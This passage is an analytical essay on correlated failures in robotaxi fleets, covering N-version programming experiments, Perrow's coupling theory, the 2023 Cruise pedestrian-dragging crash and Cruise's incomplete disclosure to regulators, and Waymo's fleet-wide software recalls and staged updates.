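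A very different fleet could produce the same statistics. Suppose that fog arrives in one hour out of every hundred, that each car then has a 10% chance of failing, and that no car ever fails in clear weather. The average is again one failure an hour, and the correlation and standard deviation are practically unchanged. But the foggy city has about a hundred stranded cars about every four days, while the other has a thousand at once roughly every fourteen months. The two cities need different towing services, so a city would have to know what causes the correlation as well as how large it is.

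The beta-factor model describes only the second city, because it assumes that a common cause disables everything exposed to it. Real causes will often affect only part of a fleet, since some cars are parked, in another district, or running an older software release. The model also deals with backups, where harm occurs when the last one fails. In a fleet, each car that fails in traffic can cause harm, even if all the others are working.

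The value of β usually depends on judgement too. Engineers often derive it from checklists about design, procedures and environment. One checklist from 1987 gives values from 0.001 to 0.30, using weights that experts chose for each answer. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapted the approach to software in digital control systems. Values derived for industrial equipment are a poor guide to robotaxis, whose surroundings change from one street to the next.

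### Programs that fail on the same inputs

N-version programming is meant to avoid common causes of failure by having separate teams write their own versions of the software. The versions all run on the same input, and the system follows the majority. If each version failed independently on one input in a thousand, any two would fail together on one in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It first had to pass 200 random trials, a different set for each program so that the trials would not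 filter out the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already come through several million tests. Six of the student programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 125 inputs. The result was about 100 standard deviations from what independence predicts, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

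The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This omission made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those. The same faults appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so that people working alone make mistakes on the same parts.

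Knight and Leveson were careful not to overstate their result. It came from one problem and from short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little experience outside their degrees. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, took a similar view in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can show that separate versions fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it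 as an axiom.

AI can now write programs cheaply, so people are again trying multiple versions of the same program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents, using 23 AI models and three programming languages. They too found substantial common-mode failure.

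Cars in one fleet have far more in common than those students' programs did, because they run copies of the same code. Two copies in the same state that receive the same input should make the same mistake. The experiment also suggests that rival companies' cars could fail on some of the same inputs, even if the companies wrote their software independently. It cannot show whether cars would fail at the same time, because Knight and Leveson gave every program the same input, whereas cars on different streets receive different inputs.

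### Whether shared software couples a fleet

Common-cause failure is hard to place in Perrow's theory. His table lists common-mode connections under complexity, although such failures sound like coupling. Reliability engineers add to the confusion by using "coupling factor" to mean only something that several items have in common.

On a strict reading, shared software does not couple a fleet. In *Accidents, Normal*, tight coupling is what allows failures to cascade. A robotaxi that misreads a sign has no effect on a robotaxi across town, which would still stop even if engineers towed the first car away before it reached the sign. The blocked tunnel does tightly couple cars, and so, in a way, does the depot queue, which has no slack once the chargers are full.

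The opposite answer treats the whole fleet as the system. The release and the cloud services are then parts of it, just as the cars are, and the relevant connection runs from the shared part to each car. For example, if a car may move only while a distant server confirms its route every few seconds, the whole fleet stops almost at once when the server stops. This connection is tight by Perrow's list because it allows no delay and no substitute, although no car has acted on another.

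The second answer is better for a fleet, but sharing and tight coupling are still different things. A car that could drive for an hour on a stored map would share the server just as fully but depend on it much less tightly. A defective release may cause no trouble for months, long enough for engineers to withdraw it. Shared software by itself therefore makes a fleet more complex, but it couples the fleet tightly only where a problem in the shared part reaches the cars before anyone can intervene.

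*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies Perrow's chart to AI in general. It plots "Current AI" as complex but loosely coupled, near universities, and "Future AI Models" as complex and tightly coupled, near nuclear plants. The authors considered current AI loosely coupled because few systems at the time fed one AI model's output into another. They expected errors to spread along such chains as they became common. They also add two properties to Perrow's complexity and coupling. AI is easily available, so the possible points of failure are spread across the world, and it is incomplete, meaning that it works only up to a certain level of accuracy and performs poorly in situations unlike its training data.

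Driving is one of the essay's two case studies, but the essay considers only the danger inside a single car. If engineers connected a language model to the brakes and steering, two complex and incomplete systems would become tightly coupled. The essay suggests a confirmation screen so that a person approves an operation before the car performs it. It doesn't discuss many cars running the same software. Since it measures coupling by whether one model feeds another, a fleet of identical robotaxis that never exchanged a message would presumably count as loosely coupled. This repeats the strict answer and overlooks the distant server. It was also odd for the essay to say in 2023 that AI was unlikely to cause deaths any time soon, since a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe nearly five years earlier.

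### The fleet argument

The case for treating a fleet as one system in Perrow's sense has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The cars in a fleet share software, updates and services.
2. Sharing makes their failures dependent.
3. Dependent failures can do harm that no single crash can.
4. So the fleet, and not only the car, belongs on Perrow's chart.

Each premise is a factual claim that needs its own evidence. The first is the easiest to support, since Uber's whole XC90 fleet ran one system and today's operators develop their software centrally. But the degree of sharing can vary. An operator may run different releases in different cities, and a car may or may not depend continuously on the cloud.

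Knight and Leveson's experiment and research on other kinds of software indirectly support the second premise. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Bommasani and colleagues on how systems built from shared components tend to reject the same people. Direct evidence would be records of several robotaxis failing from the same cause. The Tempe crash is not direct evidence because it involved only one car.

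One failure can also make another less likely, which Rausand and Lundteigen call negative dependence. A company creates it by repairing its whole fleet after one crash, as Uber did in 2018. Sharing may therefore raise the chance of many failures in the same hour and lower the chance of the same failure next year, so evidence for the premise needs a stated time period.

The third premise holds only if cars failing together can do something that they could not do singly. If a hundred cars each dent a bumper in the same hour, the damage is just a hundred dented bumpers. Obstruction of the emergency services may be a case where the premise holds. Koopman and Widen use it as an example in their proposal to redefine safety for autonomous systems. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) takes up the example and places the risk at three levels: the robotaxi, the city's transport and society's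 emergency response. An ambulance can usually drive round one stopped car, but a hundred might close every route to the hospital, and a patient harmed by the delay may be nowhere near any of them.

Even if all three premises hold, they establish only that a fleet belongs on Perrow's chart as a single system, and the chart also includes the post office. The fleet could still be in a safe part of the chart if its interactions were easy to follow or if it had plenty of slack. Placing it beside the nuclear plant would require evidence that failures in the shared parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw and reach the cars too fast for anyone to stop them.

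## The Cruise crash of October 2023: one injury, one defect, a whole fleet stopped

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Within 24 days Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had taken all its driverless cars off American roads, and fourteen months later GM gave up the robotaxi business. The crash involved only one robotaxi, but it shows how a defect in one car can concern all the others even when they are driving normally.

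Most of the detail comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the engineer Koopman (2024) combines their timelines and advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

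### From the crosswalk to the second stop

At 9:29 pm the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane at Market Street, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the robotaxi's lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. Koopman points out that California's road rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

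Oncoming traffic then held the woman up in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi's software was tracking both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own route, and did not allow for the Nissan hitting her. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, and its driver fled.

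She landed about 21 feet in front of the robotaxi, which was travelling at 18.4 mph and hit her 0.78 seconds later. The software had not tracked her consistently after the Nissan struck her, so it registered only an unidentified object in the road. It treated the object as a possible pedestrian, but it sent the brake command only a quarter of a second before impact, and the car had slowed by just 0.5 mph when it hit her.

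Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by starting to brake the moment she landed, and thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman considers that comparison too generous. Developers often promote driverless cars for their sensors and quick reactions, and slightly earlier braking would probably have made the impact less severe.

The robotaxi's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped with her underneath 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging her along the road. Her body held the car back and made its wheels turn at different speeds. The software treated this as a fault in the car and stopped it again 8.8 seconds after the impact, with a rear tyre on her legs. Without that stop, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had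 her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's.

### Why pulling over made the injury worse

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or moved it out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, how severe the impact seemed and which side of the car had taken it. If the front of the car hit a person, the software was designed to make an emergency stop. It ranked a side impact as less severe, so it sent the car to the edge of the road to reach a minimal risk condition.

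The software worked out where an impact had occurred from the tracked object's position just beforehand. In this crash, the car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar, leaving only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

Even then, the car had no need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the software was designed to stop it. But the digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as an acceptable place to stop. If Exponent's account is right, the car would probably have stayed still if the software had correctly identified either the impact or the lane.

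Exponent found no evidence that hardware had failed or software had malfunctioned. This makes the dragging look more like one of Perrow's system accidents than the Tempe crash did. The position of a leg, a blind spot, a map error and a safety routine combined in a way that nobody at Cruise had foreseen, and staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical" when they first analysed it. Koopman argues that it is quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into another lane. Cruise could also have covered this case and many others, without foreseeing the details, by requiring the car to wait for a person's approval before moving whenever it may have hit somebody.

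Pulling over usually reduces risk, because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and may be hit from behind. But the manoeuvre is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it, and Cruise's software began it without establishing that. Koopman notes that, despite its name, a minimal risk condition means only a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Such a stop doesn't necessarily pose the lowest possible risk to everyone nearby, and in this case the car left a safer stop to reach it.

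The car requested remote assistance but did not wait for an answer. Staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, when the car was already dragging the woman. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have programmed the car to move at once because of complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic, as Cruise cars had done in 2022 after losing their connection. The public part of Exponent's report neither confirms nor rules this out. If Koopman is right, an attempt to keep the fleet from blocking traffic helped to cause the dragging.

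Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would have stopped to investigate. Some human drivers don't stop, as the Nissan's driver showed, but a person who drives on decides only for themselves, whereas Cruise had made this decision in advance for its whole fleet.

### The same defect in 950 cars

After the crash, Cruise issued recall 23E-086 for the part of its software that detects collisions and selects a response. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, filed in the United States with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) listed 950 copies of the driverless system, an estimated 100% of which had the defect. The affected software dated back to 26 October 2021, so Cruise had been running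 cars with the defect for almost two years before the crash.

Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to estimate how often the problem might recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, on average. How often a fleet would have such a collision depends on the number of cars. The table is based on an assumed 20,000 miles per car per year.

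| Cars | Miles a year | Collisions, at one per 100 million miles | Collisions, at one per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | One in 5,000 years | One in 500 years |
| 950 | 19 million | About 0.2 a year | About 2 a year |
| 20,000 | 400 million | 4 a year | 40 a year |
| 100,000 | 2 billion | 20 a year | 200 a year |

A single car would almost certainly be scrapped before the defect hurt anyone, but a fleet of 100,000 cars running the same code would have a collision like this every two to 18 days.

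Both the mileage and the fleet size are uncertain. A busy robotaxi may drive much more than 20,000 miles a year. At 250 kilometres a day, the figure assumed earlier for Baidu's cars, the yearly totals would nearly triple. But Cruise did not have 950 cars on the road at once, because California had limited the number it could operate after one of its cars collided with a fire truck in August 2023.

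Cruise's record gives a rough check on the range. The company described the crash as its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. If the true rate were one collision per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million miles would be about 39%, compared with about 5% if the rate were one per 100 million miles. The crash fits the pessimistic end of Cruise's range better, but one event is weak evidence about a rate, and nobody would have estimated the rate if the crash had not happened.

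*A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the death rate on American roads in 2025 at 1.1 per 100 million miles, or about 22 deaths in the 2 billion miles that 100,000 cars would drive. This is not directly comparable with Cruise's figure, which counts collisions that risk serious injury, many of which would not be fatal. Still, 20 to 200 such collisions a year from a single defect would be serious for a fleet that its operator promotes as safer than human drivers.

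This defect would cause repeated rather than simultaneous failures, because the trigger, a person low on the ground directly in front of a car, is unrelated to what is happening to other cars. Even at 200 collisions a year, the average gap between them would be 44 hours, and the chance of another within an hour of any given one would be about 2%. In the formula for a fleet's worst hours, the correlation r would be close to zero, even though every car has the same defect.

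The dependence between the cars appears over a longer period. An outsider had no particular reason to expect a Cruise car to drag somebody until the crash, which gave anyone who knew that the fleet ran the same software reason to expect it of every car. This makes a fleet's first accident a valuable warning, provided that the company acts on it.

The next day, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should ground its cars until it had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare situation. Koopman criticises the decision and thinks a voluntary halt could also have given Cruise more credibility with regulators.

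The recall estimate can be used to calculate the risk Vogt and West took by keeping the fleet running. Between the crash and the nationwide halt 24 days later, 950 cars driving at the assumed rate would have covered about 1.2 million miles. The chance of a repeat in that time was between 1% and 12%. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, the same delay would have led to between one and 13 further collisions. The risk was fairly small for a fleet of Cruise's size, but Vogt and West could not have known that on 3 October, because the company did not finish its estimate until the 26th. A larger operator that waited three weeks for such an estimate would probably injure more people in the meantime.

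Shared software also made the repair simple. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), Cruise sent an over-the-air update to the test cars that still had human supervisors on board, and promised to repair the driverless cars before they returned to service. The company said that a car with the new software would have stayed in place after the 2 October impact.

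However, an update reaches only the company's own fleet. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over and pushed the barrier along five parked vehicles. Issues in Science and Technology uses this example to argue that operators should learn from one another's accidents.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Two state agencies and one federal agency had power over Cruise. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued the permits to run cars without a driver, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge fares, and NHTSA could investigate defects and seek recalls. All three relied on Cruise for an account of the crash.

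At 3:45 am on 3 October, a Cruise engineer wrote in an internal chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew this before the company met regulators that morning. Staff planned to play a 45-second video from the car's cameras and let it "speak for itself". In the meetings with NHTSA and the DMV, a poor internet connection kept interrupting the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. That afternoon, city police, fire and transport officials watched the same video without interruption. They noticed the car move again and asked about it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it had.

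Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written crash reports to NHTSA. Its communications team told journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, and kept saying so for hours after senior members of the team knew this was incomplete. They were focused on early news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident and did not mention the Nissan.

People disagree about how deliberate the omissions were. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. It pointed out that NHTSA received the full video within hours, which would be unlikely if Cruise were trying to hide what it showed. The DMV said the video it saw on 3 October ended at the car's first stop, and a forensic search of the presenter's computer could not determine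 how much was shown.

Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. It heard second-hand that an employee had left the DMV meeting relieved that the officials had not noticed the dragging. AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) links to a report on a later $500,000 fine, under a headline that calls the fine a penalty for lying about the dragging. Whatever individual employees intended, they knew that the regulators might have missed the most important part of the crash, and they did not correct the oversight.

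### How one permit stopped the fleet

The California DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. The department wrote in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that suspensions have no set end date. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver.

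One of the DMV's grounds was that the behaviour of the car in the crash raised concerns about the cars Cruise was testing under a separate driverless permit. These too might be unable to respond safely to an accident involving a pedestrian. The car in the crash had been operating under Cruise's permit for public service, so the department was inferring a problem across the fleet from one car. The recall report confirmed the problem nine days later. The other ground was Cruise's silence about the dragging, which the DMV said had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

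California has no authority over cars in Arizona or Texas, but Cruise chose to halt driverless operations there on 26 October, which extended the pause to every market. It cited its new estimate of the risk, California's decision and a wish to improve public trust. The halt did not follow any new accident.

Cruise never recovered from the crash. Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the considerable time and resources the work would need. The crash did not make GM's decision inevitable. Mathews (2024) reported that GM executives had insisted for more than a year that Cruise's robotaxis would return, and that the reversal came as a surprise.

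Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case on 14 January 2025, describes 1,113 reported conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five were collisions, three of which caused injuries. These figures are hard to reconcile with Cruise's statement that the October crash was its first injury to a pedestrian, although the summary does not date the other two injuries. NHTSA closed the inquiry because the recall addressed the defect and no version of Cruise's software was still operating on public roads. It therefore did not have to decide whether the repaired cars were careful enough.

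### Coupling or safeguard

One collision led to the withdrawal of hundreds of cars that had no part in it, but only the last step was tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Once the DMV had issued its order, Cruise had no substitute for the permits and no time to adjust. Before that, Vogt had called the DMV's director to ask for another solution and a colleague had tried to get a one-day delay, both without success.

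Cruise had 22 days between the crash and the suspension in which to explain the dragging or ground its own cars. The DMV had alternatives too, since in August it had only restricted the size of the fleet. Koopman argues that Cruise eventually had to shut down mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging, not because of the crash itself. If so, a frank conversation on 3 October might have kept most of the cars running, whereas nuclear plant operators cannot contain a stuck valve by disclosing it.

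The suspension also made the streets safer, at least with respect to this defect. A cascade would have spread the harm, but the order took cars off the road that could all have dragged someone because of the same fault. Control over the whole fleet worked as a safeguard, as it had when Uber halted its tests after the death in Tempe.

The safeguard was slow, though, and depended partly on luck. City officials happened to see an uninterrupted video, and the DMV heard about the dragging from another agency. Until then, the DMV was judging the fleet on an incomplete account from Cruise, whose permits were at stake.

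The shared permit may have made a full account less likely. If one bad crash can stop all of a company's cars, its employees have a strong reason to play the crash down, and doing so delays the repair of a defect that all the cars share. Cruise's staff wrote that they were "under siege" when the company was asking the DMV for permission to expand. Quinn Emanuel does not draw this conclusion, and the messages are also consistent with simple anger at inaccurate news stories. But any operator has this incentive. The Nissan's driver had a similar reason to hide, but by fleeing concealed the facts about only one driver, not a defect shared by a whole fleet.

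Stopping Cruise disrupted the public little because San Franciscans could take a Waymo, a taxi or a bus instead. In a city that relied on one fleet for much of its transport, an order to stop would leave many people stranded. A regulator there would have more reason to hesitate, and cars with a defect like Cruise's could stay on the road longer.

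## Recalls and over-the-air updates: one change reaches every car

Cruise's recall after the dragging crash covered 950 copies of its driving system, and every copy had the defect. Waymo kept expanding after Cruise stopped, and it filed at least eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026. Most covered every driverless car it had at the time. Waymo's filings are the fullest public record of robotaxis failing from shared causes and of how well software updates fix those failures.

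### What a recall count means

Most drivers whose car is recalled get a letter and take the car to a garage. Waymo owns all its cars, so it has no owners to notify and can install new software itself. *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that Waymo issued its February 2024 notice to inform the public of an update it had begun sending out in December 2023. The notice took no cars off the road and did not interrupt Waymo's ride service.

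On the federal recall form, a manufacturer states how many vehicles may be involved and what percentage of them have the defect. For a mechanical part, the percentage can be low. If one shift at a factory tightened some bolts badly, 50,000 cars might need an inspection and only 500 a repair. Every copy of a software release has the same flaws, and Waymo reported 100% for each of its six recalls up to June 2026.

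A defect can be present in every car and still cause few failures, because most cars never meet the conditions that trigger it. On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Any of the 672 recalled cars could have hit a pole in the same circumstances, but only one did. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once. The pole had to stand within the boundaries of the road, with no hard edge on the digital map between it and the driving surface. The software had to give it a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how bad it would be to hit the object. The pole also had to be in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would steer away from.

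A recall count is therefore a poor measure of danger. It gives the number of cars with a flaw, but not how often conditions trigger the flaw or how much harm results. The table adds the incidents that Waymo reported. The November 2026 figures come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). The others come from Waymo's filings.

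| Filed | Cars | What the cars did | Known incidents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Mispredicted the path of a pickup on tow at an angle | 2 collisions | Update over about three weeks |
| June 2024 | 672 | Failed to avoid a pole within the road | 1 collision | Software update in six days, plus a new map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 16 collisions | Update over seven weeks |
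| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on too soon | 12 citations | Update over 12 days |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater on faster roads but did not stop | 1 car entered a flooded road | Limits on where and when cars drive; no final remedy at filing |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones at speed | At least 13 entries | Update over two weeks |
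| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | 11 entries | No freeway driving; no final remedy at filing |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responded wrongly to police directing traffic by hand | At least 1 collision | Update by 6 November |

The number of cars recalled has grown mainly because the fleet has grown, not because the software has got worse. These counts are also among the few firm figures for the fleet's size. When NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, it estimated that 2,000 cars were involved (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Two months later, Waymo reported 3,067.

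Waymo finished the repair before filing each of its first four recalls, and more than four months before filing the one about barriers. But it filed three of its four recalls in 2026 while it was still working on a remedy.

### Two cars and one towed pickup

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how two Waymo cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards along the shared center turn lane, which is not for through traffic. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned to one side, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. The first Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later the second Waymo car hit the pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, nobody was hurt and neither car had passengers.

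Waymo traced both collisions to the same error. The truck and the pickup kept facing different directions, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go next.

Waymo described the situation as exceptionally rare, which makes the second collision stronger evidence that the two were not independent. Suppose each car had a one-in-a-million chance per day of hitting a load like this. If the collisions were independent, a fleet of 444 would have one about every six years, and two within minutes would be practically impossible. The first collision was a strong sign that any other Waymo car behind that tow truck would hit the load too.

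As far as Waymo's account shows, the first collision did not cause the second, so this was a common-cause failure rather than a cascade. In Rausand and Lundteigen's terms, the root cause was the prediction error and the coupling factor was the software release that both cars ran. Both cars met the same trigger because the tow truck carried it along the road from one to the other.

Human drivers might also have hit the pickup. But when one driver misjudges an odd load, we learn little about the next driver, who may be more cautious or more familiar with tow trucks.

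The fix for the first collision also came too late for the second car. Waymo began sending it out nine days later and took another 23 days to reach the whole fleet. That was fast enough to prevent most later collisions of this kind, but the second car would have needed the fix within minutes. A warning to avoid the tow truck might have reached it in time, but only if somebody at Waymo had understood the first collision almost immediately.

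Cars entered freeway work zones in the same pattern on a larger scale, with 12 of the 13 entries happening on two days. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one entry into a closed work zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more there on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a lane and into freeway lanes under construction.

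If 13 independent entries had fallen at random over those 38 days, the chance of seven or more on a single day would be about one in two million. The true chance is higher, but still tiny, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the period and entries could happen on fewer days. The obvious explanation is that a road closure stays in place for hours while one car after another arrives at it. Waymo gave dates but not times, so the seven cars may have entered minutes or hours apart.

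The incidents with the pickup and the work zones are direct evidence that failures in different cars can be linked. The crash in Tempe and the Cruise dragging could not provide this evidence because each involved only one driverless car. Even when a fleet's software rarely fails, failures can come in groups if the trigger remains on a busy road.

### When an update creates the defect

Most of the flaws in the table had been in Waymo's software for years, but an update caused the school bus failure.

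American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. After a software release on 20 August 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while its lights were still flashing. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and this affected an existing feature that kept the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove it forward to clear the way.

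This is an example of what Perrow called interactive complexity. The older feature was reasonable, and the new prediction method presumably worked better in other situations, but together they produced behaviour that nobody at Waymo had intended.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Police and other authorities issued 12 citations linked to the defect between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo reported no collisions and said the cars could still detect people and brake for them. That ability lowers the risk, but any car has little time to brake when a child steps out from behind a bus.

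A faulty update can quickly cause problems in many cars. On 23 October 2021 Tesla sent a new test version of its driver-assistance software to a limited group of customers. A communication fault between two chips in the car's computer made the software misjudge the movement of other vehicles, and some cars gave false collision warnings or triggered their emergency brakes without cause. Owners started to complain within a day. Tesla withdrew the release and began sending out a corrected version on 25 October. Its recall, 21V-846, covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes or injuries.

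Four years later, in October 2025, Jeep sent a wireless update to its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. After the update had installed, some cars lost power while people were driving them, and some owners reported that this happened at highway speed. Jeep withdrew the update and sent a correction.

Tesla's and Jeep's cars had human drivers, which limits the comparison with robotaxis. A driver can override false braking with the accelerator or steer a car that has lost power towards the shoulder. In a robotaxi with no driver, only the software can respond, and a software fault may be what prevents it from doing so. But a robotaxi company owns its cars, knows which release each is running and can order them all to park, whereas Tesla and Jeep had to rely on customers to notice the problem and install the fix.

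A faulty update can disable many cars on the same day, even without a storm or a power cut, if the fault is triggered by something every car does, such as starting its computer or driving for an hour. Waymo's prediction error, by contrast, had no effect until a car met an unusual tow truck.

### Staged release and rollback

Operators use staged release to limit how many cars get a new defect. They install new software on a small group of cars first, watch how those cars behave, and extend it to more cars only if nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, they can limit how long the cars have the defect by returning them to the previous version, which is called rollback. In Perrow's terms, both methods add slack between the developers and the cars on the road.

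Staging works well against faults that appear quickly and often. A release that made one car in twenty brake for no reason would probably reveal itself within hours in a group of 100 cars. Rare faults are much harder to catch. If a defect causes an incident on average once every L miles, the chance of at least one incident in a trial of m miles is:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−m/L)

Suppose that 50 cars each drive 150 miles a day with the new release, and that a defect in it causes one incident per million miles. In a week, the cars cover 52,500 miles and have about a 5% chance of at least one incident. Raising that chance to 95% would take three million miles, or 400 days of testing. Once 3,000 cars have the release, they cover a million miles in just over two days. A rare defect will therefore often show up only after the release reaches the whole fleet.

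That may be what happened with the school buses. The defective release was dated 20 August 2025, but Waymo didn't deploy it broadly until mid-September. The company knows of no case before 22 September, so several weeks of limited use apparently gave no warning. A trial in late August may also have involved few school buses, since the school year was just beginning in many places. A staged release has to last long enough, and cover enough kinds of roads and weather, for the cars to encounter the conditions that matter.

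Waymo also releases its repairs in stages, at very different speeds. After the crash with the pole, it updated the software of 672 cars in six days. The school bus fix took 12 days to reach every car, and the last update for gates and chains took seven weeks. Reports conflict on how Waymo installed the update after the pole crash. In The Drive's *waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score*, engineers reportedly installed it in person at the company's shop, whereas Hope (2024), in *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Recalled After Driving Into Pole*, describes an over-the-air update. If The Drive is right, the size of the workshop limits how fast a repair, or a mistake, can spread.

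Releasing a repair cautiously leaves the cars that are waiting for it with the old defect. The last of the 12 school bus citations came on 14 November, nine days after Waymo started to send out the fix and three days before it finished. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) dates the last known collision with a barrier to 11 December 2024, about five weeks into the release of the remedy. Waymo did not specify which version either car was running, so it is unclear whether a faster release might have prevented these incidents or the repair was incomplete.

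Sending an update to every car at once fixes existing defects soonest, but any new defect in the update also reaches the whole fleet at once. The best pace depends on whether the existing defect or a possible new one is the greater danger. A fix for a defect that could kill someone this week justifies a faster release than a change that makes rides smoother.

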